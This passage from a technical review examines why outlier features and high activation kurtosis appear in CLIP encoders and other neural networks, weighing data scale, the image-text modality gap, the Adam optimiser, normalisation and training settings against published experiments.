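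Models of biological sequences resemble language models but are not trained on human language. Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Low-Cost Genomic Foundation Models via Outlier Removal*, studied DNABERT-2, a 117-million-parameter model that fills in hidden pieces of DNA. Its published version had an average kurtosis of 39.7 and a largest activation of 53.6. These values come from research on quantisation and are not comparable with the kurtosis of CLIP's output, but they can be compared with those of other versions of DNABERT-2.

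When Luo and colleagues trained the design again, average kurtosis was 270.9, almost seven times as high. They then changed softmax so that an attention head can give every token almost no weight, which lowered average kurtosis by 92%. These outliers do not require human language, and their size can vary a lot between two versions of one design.

However, DNABERT-2 does not rule out the frequency account, because some of its tokens can still be much more common than others. Its vocabulary consists of 4,096 short stretches of DNA, which an algorithm builds by repeatedly merging pieces that often occur together.

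Protein models are a harder test for that account, because their tokens are single amino acids. Puccetti and colleagues found no outlier dimensions in ESM, a protein transformer, or in wav2vec, which learns from audio. They attributed this to vocabularies of only 30 to 40 tokens, compared with tens of thousands in language models. But *Long-context Protein Language Modeling Using Bidirectional Mamba with Shared Projection Layers* (2024) reports massive activations, above 400 in some layers, in ESM2-650M, a later model from the same family. The two findings are compatible, since massive activations affect only a few tokens and may not meet Puccetti and colleagues' criteria. A small vocabulary may therefore prevent outlier dimensions but not massive activations. The same paper found no massive activations in its own protein model, which uses Mamba layers instead of attention, so whether they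 appear may depend more on architecture than on data.

Speech recognition is less informative about whether outliers need language. *Outlier Reduction with Gated Attention for Improved Post-training Quantization* (Wagner, Baumann and colleagues, 2024) reports outliers in smaller versions of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. Whisper takes in sound, but it is trained to write transcripts, and the part that writes them also takes text as input.

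### The modality gap

CLIP's high kurtosis may have a cause specific to matching images with text. Training pulls each image's vector towards its caption's vector, yet image and text vectors end up in separate regions of the shared space. Researchers often measure this separation, called the modality gap, by scaling every vector to length 1 and taking the distance between the average image vector and the average text vector.

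*Two Effects, One Trigger* (Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2024) compared these averages one coordinate at a time. Most coordinates had nearly the same average for images and texts, but a few differed greatly, and two were enough to separate all the images from all the texts. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (Sharma and Saxena, 2026) found that, across 23 combinations of encoder and dataset, a single direction accounted for 94.4% to 99.9% of the squared distance between the averages. These results are compatible because one direction can combine several large coordinates.

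A coordinate that is large for nearly every image but not for texts is an outlier feature, and it also contributes to the gap. *ANSEL Photobot* (2023), a paper about a robot photographer, reports finding such coordinates by chance. In the CLIP model it used, coordinates 413 and 644 were much larger than the rest for all images, while the large coordinates for texts were 316 and 440.

#### How much kurtosis could the gap explain?

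A simple model gives a rough idea. Suppose that each vector has 512 entries and length 1, and that the gap, of size $g$, is split equally among two coordinates that are large only for images and two that are large only for texts. Each of the large entries then has a magnitude of $g/2$. If the other 510 entries of an image vector are Gaussian noise, its kurtosis is approximately

$$K \approx 512\left[\frac{g^4}{8} + \frac{3\,(1-g^2/2)^2}{510}\right].$$

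A gap of 0.8 gives a kurtosis of about 28, well within the range Crabbé and colleagues found for web-trained CLIP encoders. A gap of 0.35 gives only about 3.6.

Both small and large modality gaps occur in practice. *Mind the Gap* (2022), which first described the modality gap, reports a gap of 0.35 in a model with 512 output entries trained on 3 million captioned images. Schrodi and colleagues report gaps of 0.81 to 0.96 on ImageNet for models trained on unfiltered web collections of up to 12.8 billion pairs. The ImageNet-Captions encoders could therefore have a modality gap and still have a kurtosis near 3, if the gap is small or spread over many coordinates. A spread-out gap might also help explain why these encoders seem to have weak privileged directions but no outlier features.

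The gap may also partly explain why OpenAI's encoders have a higher kurtosis than those trained on LAION-400M, a dataset of similar size. In the models that Schrodi and colleagues compared, filtering the data with CLIP to remove poorly matched pairs made the gap smaller. LAION-400M was filtered this way, but OpenAI could not have done the same with its original dataset because CLIP did not exist yet, so its encoders may have a larger gap.

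No published study seems to have tested how much of CLIP's kurtosis comes from the modality gap. A simple check would be to remove the coordinates whose averages differ most between images and texts from the image vectors, then recalculate the kurtosis. If it fell to about 3, the outlier features and the gap would largely be the same thing. That would still not prove that captions caused the outlier features, because an outlier that arose in the image encoder for some other reason would also separate images from texts.

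#### Changing only the captions

Schrodi and colleagues trace the gap to information missing from captions. A caption mentions only a small part of what a picture shows, and the image encoder cannot predict which part. This limits how closely it can match images to their captions. They argue that the model compensates by using a few coordinates to make images and texts less similar overall.

One test used pictures of handwritten digits that varied in five other attributes, such as colour and thickness. The images stayed the same while the captions varied, naming the digit and one to five of the attributes. The gap shrank as the captions became more complete, and it could close when they named all five, even if it had been large at the start of training.

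They then trained three CLIP ResNet50s on CC-12M, one with the full captions, one with half of each caption and one with a quarter. The gap was smaller with fuller captions. Since the three encoders share the same design and images, measuring their output kurtosis would directly test whether text makes outlier features more likely. If kurtosis rose as the captions became shorter, the text would have to be the cause.

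## Optimisers and training settings with the data held fixed

The data-scale argument assumes that the amount of training data is the only difference that could explain why some encoders have outlier features and others don't. Researchers can test this by changing how a network trains while keeping the data the same. If outliers then appear or disappear, data scale cannot be the whole explanation. Most of these experiments used language models, where outliers cause the most trouble for quantisation.

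CLIP's training task gives a reason to doubt that data alone produces outlier activations. The loss depends only on the cosine between an image vector and a caption vector. Rotating the outputs of both encoders in the same way leaves every cosine unchanged, so nothing in the images or captions favours one output coordinate over a mixture of several. Data could make one direction dominate the outputs, but something else in training has to align that direction with a single coordinate.

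### Why Adam favours the axes

The main suspect is Adam, the optimiser behind most transformers. An optimiser uses the gradient, which lists how quickly the error changes with each parameter. Plain gradient descent multiplies the gradient $g$ by a learning rate $\eta$ and subtracts the result from the parameters. Adam rescales the step for each parameter $\theta_i$ separately:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \eta\,\frac{m_i}{\sqrt{v_i}+\epsilon}.$$

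Here $m_i$ is a running average of the parameter's gradient, $v_i$ is a running average of the squared gradient, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the gradient stays the same for many steps, $m_i$ and $\sqrt{v_i}$ have the same size. Every parameter with a non-zero gradient then moves by about $\eta$, whatever the gradient's size.

Suppose a model has two parameters, the gradient is (5, 0) and the learning rate is 0.1. Leaving out the minus sign, gradient descent takes a step of (0.5, 0) and Adam a step of (0.1, 0). If the axes are rotated by about 37 degrees, the gradient of the same problem becomes (4, 3). Gradient descent then takes a step of (0.4, 0.3), which is the same step as before in the new coordinates. Adam takes a step of (0.1, 0.1), which is (0.14, 0.02) in the original coordinates, a longer step in a slightly different direction.

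Adam's path therefore depends on the choice of axes, unlike that of gradient descent. This explains how coordinates can become special, but not why a few of them grow so large. To investigate why, He and colleagues split each change in kurtosis into parts. If a training step changes the activations by $\Delta$, the average fourth power changes by a term proportional to $\Delta$, another proportional to $\Delta^2$, and smaller terms. The first can be positive or negative, but the second is never negative.

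In a language model with 130 million parameters, the squared term drove most of the growth. A lower learning rate or a larger $\epsilon$ made it smaller. However, these runs used Adam without its running average of gradients. When He and colleagues restored the average, the first term dominated instead, so the account is incomplete for standard Adam.

### From suspicion to a direct test

Elhage and colleagues settled on Adam as the cause of outlier activations by ruling out other causes in their 200-million-parameter model. Layer normalisation treats the coordinate axes slightly differently from other directions because it subtracts the mean and multiplies by learned factors. But when they trained a model without this difference, its activations were just as heavy-tailed, or slightly more so.

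Elhage and colleagues then considered rounding errors as a possible cause. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding a small number to a large one can erase part of the small one. A network might avoid this by keeping large and small quantities in separate coordinates. To test this, they trained two models with fixed random rotations between the running sum and the layers. Both could learn the same functions as an ordinary transformer, and they predicted text equally well.

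In one model, every layer used the same rotation. The running sum had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3, but once rotated into the axes the layers use, the same vectors were about as heavy-tailed as in an ordinary model. The outliers therefore lay along the axes in which the weights are stored, which are also the axes Adam uses. In the other model, each layer had its own rotation, and only small tails appeared, mainly in early layers. Large outliers apparently build up only when many layers share the same axes.

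This is good evidence against rounding errors as the cause, and it fits the Adam explanation well. But Elhage and colleagues did not train a model with another optimiser, and they say an unidentified mechanism could still be involved.

In *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus (2024) trained a 12-million-parameter language model on TinyStories, a collection of simple, computer-generated children's stories. The excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) of its activations rose above 100 with Adam, but stayed near zero throughout training with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is gradient descent on random batches of data.

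SGD needed about 16 times as many steps as Adam to reach the same error, so long training alone did not produce outliers. The Adam model also shows that outliers do not require diverse data, since its training set of children's stories with a small vocabulary is among the narrowest text datasets. But the experiment covers only one small design, and Caples and Neuhaus do not settle how Adam aligns features with the axes.

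He and colleagues found a similar difference in an image classifier without attention. They trained a six-layer residual MLP on CIFAR-10, where SGD and Adam learn at similar speeds. Kurtosis was always higher with Adam, peaking at around 40 in individual layers. Kurtosis fell during training when the model used SGD and normalisation layers.

### Larger models and better optimisers

SGD is too slow for most transformers, so He and colleagues also tested SOAP, an optimiser that applies Adam in a rotated set of axes. It computes the rotation from the gradients and updates it during training. The team trained 125-million-parameter versions of OPT on about 12 billion tokens from books and Wikipedia. In the table, "standard" is the usual pre-norm design, and "protected" is their own Outlier Protected block. Their kurtosis measure equals 1 when there are no outliers.

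| Training settings | Kurtosis, standard | Kurtosis, protected | Perplexity, standard | The same in 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW with default settings | 25.6 | 3.6 | 16.00 | 63.4 |
| Without dropout | 46.7 | 7.1 | 15.53 | 105.9 |
| Also a higher learning rate | 61.4 | 12.0 | 15.40 | 59.0 |
| Also a larger $\epsilon$ | 43.6 | 6.0 | 15.19 | 216.2 |
| SOAP instead of AdamW, with the original $\epsilon$ | 5.1 | 1.2 | 14.80 | 16.43 |

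With the same training text and model design, switching the optimiser from AdamW to SOAP reduced kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1, and the model predicted text better. AdamW is a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at every step (weight decay), separately from the gradient update.

The Outlier Protected block removes the normalisation layers before attention and the feed-forward block. To keep training stable, it scales down what each block adds to the running sum and normalises the queries and keys inside attention. Using AdamW, He and colleagues also tested the block in larger models. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 6 billion tokens, the standard design reached an average kurtosis of more than 600, while the protected version stayed below 10 and learned equally well. With 1.2 billion parameters and 90 billion tokens, the protected version's kurtosis was at least ten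 times lower than the standard design's throughout training.

Neither Adam nor normalisation alone is therefore enough to produce extreme outliers. According to He and colleagues, the outliers in large language models come from the combination of the two. This also helps explain why Elhage and colleagues could conclude that layer normalisation was not the cause. They removed only its dependence on the axes, while He and colleagues removed the normalisation itself.

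#### A dominant direction can remain

A network trained with SOAP can have low kurtosis even when its activations are concentrated in a few directions. Suppose every input produces the vector (1.41, 0). The kurtosis measure used by He and colleagues is then 2, its maximum in two dimensions. If every input produces (1, 1), the measure is 1, its minimum. The activations lie along a single direction in both cases, but only the first case has an outlier feature.

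He and colleagues derive a general version of this relation. When a network gives many inputs similar vectors, either a few feature dimensions are much larger than the rest or the dimensions are strongly correlated. In their models, AdamW produced the large dimensions, and SOAP produced the correlations. The vectors for different inputs were more alike with SOAP than with AdamW, although kurtosis was much lower.

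So the optimiser may determine whether a shared direction appears as an outlier feature, while the data, the task or the architecture creates the direction. In that case, data could still contribute to outlier features even if Adam is necessary for high kurtosis.

#### Training without outliers at scale

Kaul and colleagues built OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradients before Adam rescales them and then rotates the result back. They combined it with a change to softmax that lets an attention head give every token little weight. In GPT-2 models, the combination reduced activation kurtosis from 77.9 to 7 at 60 million parameters, from 141.5 to 7.3 at 130 million, from 161.8 to 3.1 at 350 million and from 351.0 to 3.0 at 1.4 billion. Perplexity did not change significantly. The optimiser and the softmax change each reduced outliers, so OrthoAdam accounts for only part of the drop.

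Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of this kind in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens and measured an excess kurtosis of 0.04, compared with about 1,819 for a model trained in the standard way. They used Muon, an optimiser that gives the main directions of a weight matrix's update roughly equal strength. Rotating the matrix rotates the update in the same way, so Muon does not favour the coordinate axes. They also used normalisation with a single learned factor, and an extra learned matrix that spreads out large values in the token vectors.

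This model was trained on a trillion tokens, a large and varied dataset, so it is the clearest evidence that data scale does not guarantee outlier features. It does not show which of the three changes mattered most.

Avoiding Adam need not make a model worse either. *The Row Normalization Puzzle in Muon* (2026) reports that Muon outperformed AdamW in models with 286 million, 1.38 billion and 6.44 billion parameters, trained on 2.2, 14.6 and 19.7 billion tokens. But Muon trained only the matrices inside the transformer layers, which hold about a quarter of the largest model's parameters. AdamW trained the rest, so a model "trained with Muon" can still have parts whose axes are special. The paper also tested NorMuon, which rescales the rows of each update and had a lower error than Muon for most of training. Each row corresponds to a single output coordinate, so NorMuon may partly restore the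 special role of the axes. The paper does not report kurtosis for any of these models.

### Weight decay, dropout, clipping and number format

Researchers at Cohere also challenged the link between outliers and scale. Dettmers and colleagues had seen outliers spread to every layer at around 6.7 billion parameters, the same size at which 8-bit quantisation stopped working. Yet OPT-175B was hard to quantise, while BLOOM-176B, a language model of almost the same size, was much easier.

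For *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, the researchers trained versions of one 6-billion-parameter design from scratch, changing only the training settings. Each run lasted up to 75,000 steps with batches of 256 texts. At the maximum length of 2,048 tokens per text, this comes to about 39 billion tokens. They then measured how much accuracy the models lost on eight language tasks after conversion to 8-bit:

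- **Weight decay:** With a strong decay of 0.1, the model lost 0.09% of its accuracy. With a weak decay of 0.001, it lost 1.36%.
- **Dropout:** More dropout led to larger losses.
- **Gradient clipping:** Shrinking gradients longer than 1 reduced the loss.
- **Number format:** Models trained in fp16 lost more than models trained in bf16. Both formats use 16 bits, but fp16 reserves 5 for the exponent and bf16 reserves 8, so very small numbers turn into zero more easily in fp16. With fp16 and a weight decay of 0.01, the loss was 1.73%.

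In a typical layer, the rounding error was also 6.9 times as large with the fp16 number format as with bf16. The spectral norm of the attention weights, which is the largest factor by which a matrix can lengthen a vector, was four times as large. BLOOM was trained in bf16 and OPT in fp16, which may explain part of the difference between them.

The researchers then combined the best settings in a model with 52 billion parameters. The paper reports the model's average change after 8-bit conversion as a 0.26% loss in one place and a 0.08% gain in another, but the change is tiny either way. On three of the tasks, the model lost 0.01%, while OPT-66B, the nearest OPT model in size, lost about 42%.

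This is strong evidence that size alone does not make language models hard to quantise. It is weaker evidence about outliers, because the paper found no clear link between the number of outlier dimensions and the loss from quantisation. Outliers and quantisation loss can also move in opposite directions. In a table from He et al., raising $\epsilon$ lowered kurtosis from 61.4 to 43.6, but the 8-bit model's perplexity rose from 59.0 to 216.2.

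The measures may also give conflicting results for dropout. More dropout made the Cohere models harder to quantise, but removing it from the standard OPT model nearly doubled kurtosis. The two studies used different model sizes and datasets, so the effect of dropout on outliers remains unclear.

Weight decay can also affect outliers through the normalisation layers. By default, OPT's training code does not apply weight decay to the learned factors in these layers. *Quantizable Transformers* reports that doing so strongly affected the size of the outliers. In the 125-million-parameter model, the largest activation was about 340 without this decay and 88 with it. Average kurtosis was around 2,000 in both cases, however, so the smaller outliers still stood out about as much from the other activations.

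### How CLIP and the supervised encoders were trained

Both the CLIP and the ImageNet-trained encoders were trained with Adam or its variant AdamW. These results would undermine the comparison between them if only the CLIP encoders had used Adam. Crabbé and colleagues used AdamW for fine-tuning and for the supervised ResNets, which are traditionally trained with SGD. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* reports that OpenAI trained CLIP with Adam and applied weight decay separately. The published recipe for the supervised vision transformers, from the software library torchvision, also uses AdamW.

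| | OpenAI's CLIP | Supervised ResNets | Supervised ViTs | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 32,768 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 256 |
| Highest learning rate | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.00003 |
| Weight decay | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Passes over the data | 32 | 90 | 300 | 10 |
| Images processed | 12.8 billion | 115 million | 384 million | 13 million |
| Training steps | 390,000 | 113,000 | 94,000 | 50,000 |

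The choice of optimiser therefore cannot explain why CLIP encoders have outlier features and the supervised encoders do not. Adam may be necessary for these features, but it is evidently not enough to produce them.

For the ResNets, the learning rate and weight decay make the difference from CLIP harder to explain. In He and colleagues' experiments, higher learning rates led to larger outliers, and in the Cohere experiments, weak weight decay made quantisation harder. The supervised ResNets were trained with twice CLIP's learning rate and a twentieth of its weight decay. If these settings mattered most, the supervised ResNets should have had the stronger outliers, but their kurtosis was only 2.9. The supervised vision transformers were trained with stronger weight decay than CLIP, which could have helped to prevent outliers.

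Weight decay cannot explain the effect of fine-tuning either. At every step, AdamW shrinks each weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay. The learning rate during fine-tuning averaged about half its highest value, so decay alone would shrink a weight by about 7% over 50,000 steps. The gradients from the new task must account for most of the fall in kurtosis, even though Adam was still the optimiser.

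Training length is a more serious alternative to data scale as an explanation for outliers. OpenAI's encoders processed about 110 times as many images as the supervised ResNets, counting repeats, but took only 3.5 times as many steps because their batches were much larger. The difference in training length is therefore modest if outliers grow with the number of updates, but very large if they grow with the number of images processed. In the experiments of He and colleagues, AdamW produced higher kurtosis than SOAP at several batch sizes with the total amount of text held fixed, but none of those batches were close to CLIP's in size.

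Two smaller differences could also matter. OpenAI did not apply weight decay to the learned factors in normalisation layers. Crabbé and colleagues do not say whether they made the same exception, and the usual AdamW implementation in PyTorch applies weight decay to all parameters by default. OpenAI also used 16-bit arithmetic and stored Adam's running averages in 16 bits to save memory. Crabbé and colleagues do not give the number format for their ResNets.

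The CLIP ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M has only about a quarter of the kurtosis of OpenAI's. Neither batch size nor the number of passes over the data can account for the gap because, according to the OpenCLIP documentation, both models used the same batch size and made 32 passes over their data.

Fahradyan and colleagues trained their small networks with Adam and, except for the MLP, without weight decay. Both choices may have encouraged large activations. The researchers did not repeat any run with SGD, and they acknowledge that they do not know what drives massive activations during training. Repeating the ResNet18 run with SGD would show whether the optimiser matters as much there as in language models.

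### What data may still contribute

Changing the optimiser can remove outliers, so data scale is not sufficient to produce them, but data could still determine how strongly they appear under Adam. Image experiments by He and colleagues support this possibility. They trained a ViT-B with 86 million parameters on ImageNet-1k for 150 passes, using AdamW and the standard pre-norm design. Average kurtosis peaked at around 20 and then fell sharply. Language models of similar size and design reached far higher values, so He and colleagues concluded that neither the architecture nor AdamW explains the difference.

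The remaining difference could come from the data or from the task, since one network predicts the next token and the other predicts a class. The later fall in kurtosis makes it less likely that longer training on ImageNet-1k would be enough to produce outliers. But the shrinking learning rate over the same period may have caused that fall.

He et al. also found that whitening the images was important for seeing outliers in the MLP trained on CIFAR-10. Whitening transforms the pixel values so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. It does not change the number or subjects of the images, so the statistical structure of the data can affect outliers even when the amount of data stays the same.

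In *S2D*, Chavan, Lele and colleagues (2026) examined encoders more like those in the original comparison: the ViT-B image encoders from the image-text models CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP2. Each later model had more extensive training, and the largest activations in the feed-forward layers grew from each model to the next. In the fifth layer, the spectral norm of the weights rose from 3.06 to 4.86 to 10.8. The three strongest directions of the weight matrix accounted for 14% of the largest activation in CLIP, 89% in SigLIP and 95% in SigLIP2.

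Chavan and colleagues attribute outlier activations to prolonged training with AdamW. Their comparison fits the data-scale claim equally well, because the amount of data grew with the length of training, and other parts of the recipe changed too. They did not train any of these encoders from scratch with a different optimiser.

In a test of whether a different optimiser can remove existing outliers, large activations remained in the ninth layer of SigLIP2 after fine-tuning with either AdamW or Muon. A penalty on the strongest directions of the weight matrices reduced these activations substantially. There is no particular reason to expect an optimiser that does not favour the axes to undo an alignment that earlier training created. The result suggests that CLIP encoders fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k could still have outliers in their inner layers, even though the kurtosis of their output is close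 to 3.

An experiment on CLIP could separate the effects of dataset size and optimiser. Researchers could train a ResNet50 on random subsets of CC-12M of different sizes, using both AdamW and SOAP on each subset, for the same number of steps. If kurtosis rose with subset size under AdamW but stayed near 3 under SOAP, outlier features would need both enough data and an optimiser that favours the axes. If kurtosis were equally high for all subsets under AdamW, the number of images would hardly matter in this range.
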